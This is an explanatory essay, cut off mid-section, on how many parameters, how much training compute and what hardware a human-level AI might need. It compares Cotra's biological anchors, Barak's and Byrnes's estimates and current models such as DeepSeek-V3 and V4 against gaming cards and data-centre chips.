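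At storage rates of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the 10 GB that Byrnes first estimated for a person's knowledge would fit into 22 to 40 billion parameters. His later ceiling of 100 GB would need 220 to 400 billion, about the size of the largest K2-Horizon model and well below DeepSeek-V3. The calculation is rough because the storage rates come from facts and memorised text, whereas Byrnes's figures also cover skills such as movement. It also leaves out any spare capacity a model needs while learning.

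A system that can look things up could be smaller still. DeepSeek tested both V4 models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Without tools, Flash scored 34.8% and Pro 37.7%. With web search and the ability to run code, they scored 45.1% and 48.2%. The small model with tools beat the large one without them, although running code may have helped as much as search did.

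Search doesn't completely replace knowledge. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find information on the web, Pro scored 83.4% and Flash 73.2% with the same search tool. This may be partly because a model that knows more has better ideas about where to look and recognises the answer sooner. A system also has to realise that there is something to look up. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease won't think to search for it, though searching for the symptoms might lead to it.

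None of this gives a firm minimum. A few hundred billion parameters looks like enough to store what a person knows, and perhaps a few tens of billions would be enough with good search. We can't tell from storage estimates whether anyone can train a model of that size to do everything a person can do.

### A guess from 2022

Earlier guesses were much higher. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022) suggested that a system able to work as an above-average employee in many remote jobs might need 10 to 100 trillion parameters. The largest models he discussed had about half a trillion.

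Barak reasoned partly from BIG-bench, a collection of tasks on which a score of 100 means roughly expert performance. Scores rose with the logarithm of model size, and he thought solving the whole benchmark would take a model at least ten times the size of Google's half-trillion-parameter PaLM. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, whom he cites, had guessed that 1 to 10 trillion parameters would be enough for expert performance on 80% of the tasks.

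He expected real jobs to be harder than tests. A model that is right 95% of the time does well on an exam, but in a conversation of 20 steps it has a 64% chance of going wrong at least once. An employee also has to remember what happened last week, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, about three pages. In the standard design, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text length.

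Barak called the estimate extremely rough and thought that size alone wouldn't be enough, partly because of training costs. A larger model also needs more data, so he assumed that the cost would grow with the square of the size, to about $50 billion for 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for 100 trillion.

Developers have since dealt with some of these problems without adding parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro can take in a million tokens, about 500 times as many as GPT-3, and at that length it needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek's previous model. Parameter counts also mean something different now. PaLM used all its parameters for every token, whereas Kimi K3 has more than five times as many parameters as PaLM but uses only about a fifth as many as PaLM for each token. No developer has published a model in Barak's range, although the band for GPT-5.5 extends into it.

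### What models of this size can do

To judge whether today's models meet Barak's standard, we have to look at their work. Kimi K3 finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It falls further behind on long tasks where each step depends on the last. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls and cyber security, reports that in a simulated cyber attack with many steps, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times out of ten. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to build working attacks on recent flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine, K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open model at 24% but well behind the closed ones. The evaluators had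 switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users wouldn't see the same gap.

V4-Pro looks stronger on office work, though the evidence comes from DeepSeek itself. In a blind test, human judges compared it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, such as analysing information and drafting documents. They rated V4-Pro as good or better 63% of the time. But on Toolathlon, a test of carrying out tasks with many different software tools, V4-Pro succeeded 51.8% of the time and the best model in DeepSeek's comparison, GPT-5.4, succeeded 54.6% of the time, so both would need constant supervision to do such work.

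DeepSeek also asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model. 52% said yes and another 39% leaned towards yes. Respondents also complained that it made trivial mistakes, misread vague instructions and sometimes thought for too long.

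## How much computation would training a human-level system take?

The best-known attempt to answer this question is *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report estimates when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would speed up economic growth tenfold, so that the world economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra thought a model that did remote work about as well, as fast and as cheaply as a person would be enough. She warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

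Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to produce a brain. This can be counted in several ways, so she made six estimates, which she called biological anchors. All six assume the AI methods of 2020 and depend on how much a brain computes. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, give or take a factor of ten or more.

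### The biological anchors

The simplest estimate, the lifetime anchor, is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and learns. That takes about 30 years, or a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP (Cotra, interviewed by Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2021).

She doubted that a machine could learn with so little computation. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of her report, her median for this anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times higher. She reasoned that human inventions are usually worse than their natural counterparts at first (cameras are still bulkier than eyes), and that AI models had always needed far more practice than people to learn a task. She also thought that if a transformative model cost only a million dollars to train, someone would probably have trained one already.

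For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that developers would have to repeat the whole search that produced the human brain. She estimated the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons appeared about 1.2 billion years ago. She assumed that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which implies a few thousand FLOP/s per ancestor.

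This figure leaves out the ancestors' surroundings, which a computer rerunning evolution would have to simulate along with their brains. It may therefore not be the upper limit people sometimes take it for. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that Cotra herself expected simulating the surroundings to take far more computation than storing text or simulating an Atari game.

The genome anchor describes a model that does as much computation as a brain but has only about 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. Training would find a compact recipe for a good learner, as evolution did, but would search much more efficiently. A genome can be judged only after an animal has lived, so each training example would last years. Cotra's median estimate was about 10³³ FLOP. She gave this anchor less weight because nobody builds models with so few parameters for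 their computation, and attempts to have software design neural networks hadn't worked very well.

The other three anchors start from a neural network about the size of a brain. Cotra assumed that methods in 2020 were about a hundred times less efficient than evolution's, but that a transformative model needed only a tenth of the brain's abilities. Her central guess was therefore that the model would compute ten times as much as a brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person takes in during one second, such as three or four words of text.

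She inferred the number of parameters from the amount of computation, using the ratio in existing networks. She then estimated the amount of training data from the number of parameters, using experiments with language models which suggested that the number of examples needed grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8.

Then she had to decide how long one example lasts, which she called the effective horizon length. A language model predicts a word and immediately finds out whether it was right. A program learning the video game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it finds out whether it has won, and a student may work on a maths problem for an hour before checking the answer. If a model has to practise long tasks from start to finish, each example takes much more computation:

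training FLOP ≈ FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples × 3

A reader of Cotra's report gives her median number of training examples as 22 trillion. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and 30 seconds per example, tripled to allow for the backward pass, the total is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Cotra worked with wide ranges instead of single values. Epoch AI gives the centre of her short-horizon estimate, for examples of between one second and 17 minutes, as about 10³² FLOP. The centre is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for medium horizons, up to 12 days, and 10³⁷ FLOP for long ones, up to 32 years.

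Cotra gave the three neural network anchors a combined 65% of the weight, with the most on the medium horizon. She kept 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were too low. In the interview she called the weighting the most subjective part of the exercise, and said that most of her critics had attacked the weights rather than the figures. Weighting all the anchors equally hardly changed her median date for transformative AI, but it did change the chance of its arriving within five or ten years, which mattered more to Open Philanthropy.

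### How much computation real training runs use

The rule C = 6PD gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training DeepSeek-V3, three times what a brain computes in 30 years.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is a 25-fold rise in 28 months, or about fourfold a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a blog post revisiting Cotra's report, uses Epoch AI's figure of 3.6-fold a year for the general trend.

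| Anchor | Cotra's median, in FLOP | Weight | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 20 times |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 200,000 times |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2 million times |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 60 million times |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 20 billion times |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 200 trillion times |

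If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, it would reach the lifetime median around the end of 2027. The short-horizon figure of 10³² FLOP is much further off. A nine-month run of that size would need about 12 billion chips, each working at the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer would do better to wait and start later with better ones. The length of the largest runs has been growing by about 1.4 times a year and should reach that limit around 2027, give or take two years. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster or combine several clusters to keep up that growth.

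No public estimates for the closed models released in 2026 are as solid as those for GPT-4. The companies don't say how many tokens they used, and outsiders can't estimate even the number of parameters to within a factor of ten. Open models are easier to estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on a little over 30 trillion tokens, which gives about 10²⁵ FLOP, half of GPT-4's total and a fiftieth of Grok 4's. This estimate covers only the main stage of training, on text, so any later practice on problems would add to it.

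### Does the brain tell us anything about machines?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that the amount of computation the brain uses is a very poor guide to how much an artificial method needs, because the two would use it in such different ways.

The computing power a task needs can depend heavily on the method, as old video games show. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* mentions the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that generally ran at 3 megahertz. In 2011, a programmer trying to reproduce the console's behaviour perfectly struggled to run his software at full speed on a 3 gigahertz PC, which had a thousand times the clock speed. Less exact programs had run the same games well on 25 megahertz PCs in the 1990s. If a computer sized to match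 the brain is like the PC running the perfect copy, a machine could think with far less computing power.

The record of earlier forecasts also supported Yudkowsky. He begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that machines would match people by about 2010. Others, including Ray Kurzweil, expected human-level AI when a computer as powerful as a brain became cheap. Cotra agrees that these forecasts were too early. In her view, they counted the computation needed to run a brain but underestimated the computation needed to find the program that runs on it, and her training anchors are meant to fill that gap. Yudkowsky answered that her proposal would take ten trillion times as much computation as the single brain that earlier forecasters had used, and an anchor that can shift that much doesn't constrain an estimate very well.

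A more modest defence is that the anchors give a soft upper limit. Epoch AI describes training one giant model with 2020 methods as an unusually brute-force way to build AI. If that would work by some date, a cleverer method might work sooner, and we wouldn't expect human-level AI to arrive much later than that date. This defence holds even if the brain and the machine work differently, but it assumes that brute force would work at the scale the anchors give, which is why Cotra left 10% for the chance that they are all too low. Yudkowsky accepted that the forecast was probably too late, though for his own reasons. He expected someone to invent a new approach before the computation for the old one became affordable.

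Astral Codex Ten argues that no such break had come by 2026. AI had improved mostly through larger training runs and steady gains in efficiency, much as Cotra had assumed. But her median date, around 2050, looked far too late, so Yudkowsky was right that her forecast was too late.

Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve, an input unrelated to biology. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for the same result. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that matching a well-known 2012 program took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, about 30% a year, because researchers can't directly optimise a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Epoch AI later estimated that algorithms for language models improve threefold a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, efficiency improves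 much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and recognising images at the 2012 standard had become easy.

Cotra had said that she spent the least time on her estimate of algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress and growth in computing together raised effective computation (FLOP adjusted for better algorithms) 10.7-fold a year, when she had expected 3.6-fold. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later model by Tom Davidson, based on Cotra's, and its median date moved from 2043 to 2030. The 13-year shift shows how sensitive these dates are to the model's inputs, and is weak evidence for 2030 itself.

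The same correction lowers the anchors, because six years of threefold gains reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 730. The short-horizon figure falls from 10³² to about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is still about 270 times the computation used to train Grok 4. The medium-horizon figure falls to about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. Both figures assume that gains on today's language models would carry over to a network the size of a brain, which Cotra doubted.

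### Cotra's revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date to 2040. Her main reason was that she now thought a model would only need to automate most AI research, rather than do nearly everything a remote scientist does, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest of science. She expected this to need a smaller model and shorter training examples, since AI research offers plenty of code to learn from and quick feedback.

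She also gave weight to a possibility she had underplayed, that scaling up a language model to about the size of a brain might be enough, which would take less computation. A language model's training examples last about one subjective second each, compared with an average of 32 seconds in her short-horizon anchor. Dividing that anchor's 10³² FLOP by 32 gives about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods. The correction for algorithms lowers this to about 4 × 10²⁷, or nine times the training computation of Grok 4. Whether human-level AI is a few years' growth away or decades away depends heavily on whether a model can learn long tasks from short examples.

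Astral Codex Ten tries to settle the horizon from what models can do. It rules out the shortest horizon because models can already handle tasks that take people seconds, yet they haven't transformed the economy. It also argues that a horizon of years is unnecessary, because people can split most projects into shorter parts. But the length of task a model can finish is not the same as the length of its training examples. A model may learn to work for hours from examples that each last a second, so the evidence against the short horizon is weaker than it looks.

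### How much data does a larger model need?

Cotra's rule for data went out of date in 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained many language models of different sizes to find how to get the best result from a fixed amount of computation. They found that the number of tokens should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas Cotra had used the number of parameters to the power 0.8. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

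If D = 20P, then C = 6PD becomes 120P², which is why Barak assumed that training computation grows with the square of a model's size. For dense models, we can use this formula to convert estimates of human memory into training computation. If a person's knowledge fits into 220 to 400 billion parameters, as Byrnes's 100 GB ceiling would suggest, training takes 6 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The upper end matches Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If the model needs one parameter for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, training takes 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, at least 60,000 times as much, and 2,000 trillion tokens, about 135 times as many as DeepSeek used. If the lower estimate is right, GPT-4 fell well short of people at many tasks for some reason other than a lack of training computation.

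Developers often depart from the 20-to-1 ratio of training tokens to parameters. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 22 tokens per parameter in total, but 400 per active parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was trained on more than 110 per total parameter. The 20-to-1 ratio uses the least computation to train a model of a given quality, but it ignores the computation needed to run the model afterwards. A company with many users may prefer to train a small model for longer because it costs less each time someone uses it.

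The new rule raised Cotra's estimate of the training computation, because it called for more data and she had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain. Commenters on her update thought the estimate should have fallen, since developers had just learned how to get better models from the same computation. The two views are consistent. A model that must be as large as a brain now needs more data to reach its potential, but a smaller model trained on more data might be enough if it only has to perform as well as a person.

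One commenter used this to question whether the brain's FLOP/s is the right anchor. If brains are large because a lifetime offers so little data, as Cannell suggested, a model trained on thousands of lifetimes' worth of text might match a person while computing less than a brain does. Another commenter replied that the larger network would still learn faster from new data, and he thinks fast learning is most of what we mean by intelligence.

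### Why is a person so cheap to train?

Growing from a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation that the engineer's brain uses in a year of work. Byrnes noticed that the same ratio for AI appears to be much larger. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had estimated it at "several hundred million", apparently by extrapolating from language models.

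DeepSeek-V3 falls in between. Writing 20 tokens a second nonstop for a year takes about 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and training took 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 70,000 times as much. The number of parameters cancels out because the model uses each active parameter once per token in both training and writing. The ratio therefore depends on how many tokens the model was trained on compared with how many it writes in a year. Since larger models need more training tokens, the ratio grows with size. For a dense model with 10¹⁴ parameters and 2,000 trillion training tokens, it would be about 10 million. Reaching several hundred million would take even more data, or longer examples of the kind Cotra worried about.

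Byrnes has no firm explanation for the gap, but he mentions the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that people stop learning too early for the size of their brains. By the 20-to-1 rule, a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses should read 2,000 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 13 million years at five tokens a second. Early humans died long before that, so evolution could not use the extra capacity.

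Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts it is most of the answer. He believes the brain's memory capacity is much smaller than the synapse count suggests, so the ideal training would be shorter. People's skills also tend to level off with practice, which would be surprising if their brains were millions of years short of data. And he expects the cortex to learn so differently from a language model that the rule may not apply to it even approximately.

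Some commenters on Cotra's update suggested that evolution did most of the training in advance, so that 20 years of childhood are only the last stage. But the genome is too small to pass on much detailed knowledge. Its 750 MB is less than a ten-thousandth of the information that 10¹⁴ synapses could hold, though it could still specify a very good way of learning. Others pointed to the quality of the training data. Children start with years of sights and sounds, then move on to language and schooling that adults have arranged in order, whereas language models read much of the internet in random order.

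If developers found a method that learned as efficiently as a child, training would take very little computation. Using Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10²² FLOP in 20 years. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 did about that much every day. Cotra had heard arguments that a well-ordered course of lessons would let models learn this efficiently, but didn't find them convincing. Every model she knew of had needed much more experience than a person to learn the same task, and she saw little time for that to change before developers could afford to train a human-level system without such a method.

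## What hardware does it take to run such a model?

Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 is a good test of whether an ordinary computer is enough. It was the company's fastest gaming card when it came out in 2022, and Byrnes had it in mind in 2023 when he estimated that one gaming PC could probably run a human-level AI. The card can perform about 8.3 × 10¹³ floating-point operations per second and has 24 GB of memory, which it reads at about 1 TB per second.

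### DeepSeek-V3 on one gaming card

DeepSeek-V3 uses 74 billion FLOP to write a token, so the card's arithmetic would allow about 1,100 tokens a second. But with a single user, the card has to read 37 GB of active weights (at one byte each) for each token. That takes 37 milliseconds, which limits the speed to about 27 tokens a second. This is still faster than most people read, but about 98% of the card's arithmetic capacity would go unused.

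Capacity is the bigger problem, because the full 671 GB of weights would fill 28 such cards and leave almost no room for anything else. The cards would also have to pass partial results to one another at every layer, which works inside a data centre but would be very slow over home internet connections.

### The memory a conversation takes up

Memory has to hold the KV cache as well as the weights. In each layer, attention turns every token into a key, which later tokens are compared with, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. To write the next token, the model compares the latest token with the keys of all the earlier ones and mixes their values, with closer matches counting for more. An earlier token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they never change. The software therefore computes them once and keeps them in the KV cache.

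Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. After 10,000 tokens, that would take an RTX 4090 about nine seconds per token even at its peak speed.

DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values into 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 KB per token at 16 bits per number. A conversation of 128,000 tokens, about the longest the model accepts, takes up 9 GB, more than a third of the card's memory. The card must also read the cache for every new token, so by the end of such a conversation the limit falls from 27 tokens a second to about 22. More conventional designs need much more memory. Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters stores about 516 KB per token, based on its published dimensions, or 66 GB for the same conversation.

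On a home computer, requests that run at the same time have to share the space available for tokens. In *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, Lasn (2026) ran llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, with room for 16,384 tokens and four requests at once, so each request got 4,096 tokens.

### Many users at once

Users served together can share each read of the weights, but with a mixture-of-experts model the saving starts small, because different users' tokens need different experts. If tokens chose DeepSeek-V3's experts evenly, a batch of one token from each of 32 users would need about 64% of the experts. The chips would have to read about 434 GB, or 14 GB per token. With 256 users, they would read practically the whole model, but only 2.6 GB per token, a fourteenth of what they read per token for a single user.

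If the 28 cards split the model evenly, each could read its 24 GB in 24 milliseconds. Together they could then generate about 40 tokens a second for each of the 256 users, provided the cards could exchange data instantly.

But each user needs a separate KV cache. At 8,000 tokens per conversation, the caches for 256 users take about 144 GB, or six more cards. At 128,000 tokens per conversation, they take 2.3 TB, more than three times the size of the weights.

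### Storing weights in fewer bits

Developers usually train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, but a finished model often still works when its weights are stored with fewer bits. Software makes this conversion, called quantisation, by dividing the weights into small groups, storing a scale for each group, and rounding every weight to the nearest step on that scale. Four bits allow 16 steps and two bits allow four.

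At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3 shrinks to about 336 GB, which takes 14 cards to hold, and the reading limit for one user doubles to 54 tokens a second. DeepSeek now releases some models with some of their weights already at 4 bits. According to Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026), the official version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 748 billion parameters, mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, and takes up 510 GB, or about 5.5 bits per weight on average.

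Rounding the weights can't shrink DeepSeek-V3 enough to fit on one RTX 4090, because the card's 24 GB of memory leaves less than a third of a bit for each weight. Experiments that Li cited found that models store 2 to 3.6 bits of facts per parameter, so a model that had filled its capacity would also lose some facts if its weights were rounded to fewer bits than that.

Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, compared two versions of Qwen3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. One used 4 bits per weight, which takes about 13.5 GB. The other, called Bonsai 2, allowed each weight only three values and needed a 7.2 GB file. On an RTX 3090, Bonsai 2 wrote 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version. The 4-bit weights take up 1.9 times as much memory, so the gain in speed is about what we would expect if writing speed is limited by how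 fast the card reads its memory.

On a routing test with 47 items, Bonsai 2 got 12 right and the 4-bit version got 19. The whole difference came from one field of the answers. One small test can't show how much accuracy is usually lost with three-valued weights, but it suggests that the added errors can be concentrated in one kind, which an average score might hide.

### Borrowing the computer's main memory

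A large model can also sit mostly in the computer's main memory, which is bigger and cheaper than the graphics card's memory but roughly ten times slower in a typical gaming PC. A PC that read all of DeepSeek-V3's active weights from main memory could produce only two or three tokens a second.

Software can do better because a model uses some experts much more often than others. Hackaday's *AI On Your Gaming PC* (2026) describes Strata, a program that keeps the most-used experts on the graphics card and the complete set in main memory. Strata also has the model predict several tokens ahead and check them all in a single pass, which can then produce more than one token.

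With Strata, a 125-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 can run on an RTX 5070, a gaming card with 12 GB of memory. According to IT之家's *12GB 显存显卡跑 125B Qwen3.8 模型*, a Chinese news report, the model generated 94 tokens a second at 2 bits per weight and 53 at 3 bits. The drop in speed is bigger than the difference in model size, probably because fewer experts fit on the card at 3 bits. When Hackaday asked the model about Hackaday itself, much of the answer was right, but the part about who founded the site was confused.

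Axel Labs, which is developing software to run AI privately on its users' own machines, did the same with a much larger model. It filmed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash running on one RTX 4090, with 468 GiB of main memory in use and a server processor that few gaming PCs have. The company measured 79 tokens a second while the model wrote the code for an animated picture, and an average of 43 across 18 shorter writing and coding requests.

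Long prompts were much slower. When Axel Labs gave the model a log of 128,000 tokens, the first word of the reply took 197 seconds to arrive. A model can process many prompt tokens together, so arithmetic speed matters more for reading a prompt than for writing a reply. At peak speed, an RTX 4090 would take nearly two minutes to do DeepSeek-V3's arithmetic for a prompt of that length.

### Data-centre chips and larger models

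Data-centre chips have much more memory and read it faster. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, which the company sells in racks of 72, has 288 GB and reads it at 8 TB per second. When NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 on these chips, each delivered 1,648 trillion FLOP/s, enough to write about 22,000 tokens a second if arithmetic were the only limit. But reading the active weights from memory would limit a single user to about 216 tokens a second.

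Three of these chips can hold DeepSeek-V3 with nearly 200 GB to spare. A full rack has about 20.7 TB of memory, enough for one copy of the weights and about 2,200 conversations of 128,000 tokens. At that length, each new token requires reading 9 GB of cache. The rack can read 576 TB per second, so if all 2,200 conversations ran at once, each would get at most about 29 tokens a second. Each chip exchanges data with the others at 1.8 TB per second, less than a quarter of the speed at which it reads its own memory, so speed also depends on how engineers divide the weights among the chips.

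Models with more total parameters aren't always slower. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but only 32 billion active ones, fewer than DeepSeek-V3 has, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Open-Weight Frontier (May 2026)* (2026). The largest version of Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, according to a post archived by The Code. The table assumes one byte per parameter, and its speeds are upper limits for one user on a hypothetical chip that could hold the whole model.

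| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.8, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| RTX 4090: arithmetic limit, tokens per second | 1,100 | 1,300 | 440 |
| RTX 4090: memory-reading limit, tokens per second | 27 | 31 | 11 |
| RTX 4090s needed to hold the weights | 28 | 42 | 100 |
| Blackwell Ultra: memory-reading limit, tokens per second | 216 | 250 | 84 |
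| Blackwell Ultras needed to hold the weights | 3 | 4 | 9 |

### Could one gaming PC run a human-level system?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimated a 75% chance that a PC with one RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. By "human-level" he meant able to do original science as well as John von Neumann.

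Byrnes is confident that such a system needs important new ideas, so his estimate is for a future algorithm. He estimates how much hardware it will need about three years after people widely know how to build one, and he assumes engineers will have made it much more efficient by then.

Byrnes bases the computing requirement on the brain. If 10¹⁴ synapses each pass on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second. In his estimate for the brain, Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal. Byrnes uses 1, partly because he finds it plausible that cortical neurons do little more than combine signals with logical ANDs and ORs. He also thinks that a program using the brain's methods directly, without imitating its neurons, could need perhaps 100 times less computation, though he doesn't justify that number. His upper limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, slightly more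 than an RTX 4090 delivers, doesn't include that saving.

Other estimates are higher. Carlsmith's figure of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 12 of the cards. In January 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 3,600 cards. Byrnes thought the system in that forecast could be much less capable than the one he had in mind.

The 10 GB that Byrnes originally estimated for a person's knowledge would fit on the card, which could read all of it 100 times a second. His revised ceiling is 100 GB, though he says his odds already left room for an error of that size. At 100 GB, four times the card's capacity, most of the knowledge would have to stay in main memory. This works for Strata because its model uses few of its experts at a time, and it might work for a human-level system if Byrnes is right that most memories are inactive at any moment.

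Cannell objects that GPUs reach their advertised speed only on large, dense matrices. Connections in the cortex are sparse, so a GPU treating them as dense matrices would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. He estimates that running a network the size of the brain this way would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A single mind also can't fill a batch as hundreds of users can, so memory bandwidth would limit its speed. Cannell thinks it needs 100 TB per second, which would take about 100 RTX 4090s. Far fewer GPUs would be enough if Byrnes is right that the brain's knowledge can be compressed without much extra computation.

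Byrnes lowered his odds a little after Cannell commented on a draft. If he is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that lets the brain work with little computation and will make up for it with scale. Today's largest language models may be an example.

### What single-card models can do in 2026

Current models show how much ability developers have already fit on one card, though they can't directly test Byrnes's estimate because he expects human-level AI to use a different algorithm. At 4 bits per weight, an RTX 4090 can hold a dense model with about 30 billion parameters and still have room for the KV cache.

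In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that could run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

The gap then seemed to be closing. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B had matched OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium setting, with both scoring 42 on the Intelligence Index, which combines a range of tests. In August its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 52 on a later version of the index, one point behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has about 60 times as many parameters. Qwen3.8 27B wrote 160 million tokens during the tests, nearly four times the median for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. An RTX 4090 running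 it at 4 bits for one user can write at most about 74 tokens a second, so it would take at least about 25 days to write that much.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index and based 60% of it on private tests or questions whose answers aren't public. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, while the best open-weights models scored 32. Small models scored much lower, with 14 for K2 Horizon's 36-billion-parameter model and 6 for Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026). Qwen3.8 27B would probably score above 14, since it beats the K2 Horizon model 303 to 281 on a different scale in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*.

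Some developers may have tuned their small models to the older public tests, as Epoch AI warned. But the new index also has harder tasks, such as scientific research in a terminal and changes to real software that a maintainer would accept. The gap between the leader and the best large open model also grew, from 3 points on the old index to 12 on the new one.

Small models also know less. One test in the index rewards correct answers and subtracts marks for made-up ones. Qwen3.8 27B scored −6 and the K2 Horizon model scored −11, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. This fits Li's finding that factual knowledge depends on the number of parameters.

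Small models can still be useful for routine work. Lasn tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop with 36 GB of memory. The largest, with 26 billion parameters, passed 84 of 87 checks with its thinking mode off, including all ten short programs it had to write. With thinking on, it got only five of the ten programs right and took 14 minutes instead of 51 seconds. Lasn found the models reliable at extracting data and calling tools, but they made enough mistakes with database queries and search patterns that he would check every answer.

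Someone with one gaming card and about 500 GB of main memory can run a much stronger model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Axel Labs ran on such a machine, tied for the top score, 32, among models with released weights. But it earned that score at its highest effort setting, and Axel Labs measured its writing speed with thinking off. MiniCPM5, a small open model, writes about 84,000 tokens for each task in the index. At 43 tokens a second, that would take more than half an hour.

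## How is one model split across many chips, and what must they send each other?

Training a model takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, while running it takes about one. Most of the extra memory holds gradients, which indicate the direction and strength of the adjustment to each parameter, and running averages of past gradients. For a 535-billion-parameter model that the AI research organisation Open Athena set out to train, Wojdyla puts the total at almost 8 TiB (about 8.6 TB), enough to fill 44 of NVIDIA's B200 chips before training begins.

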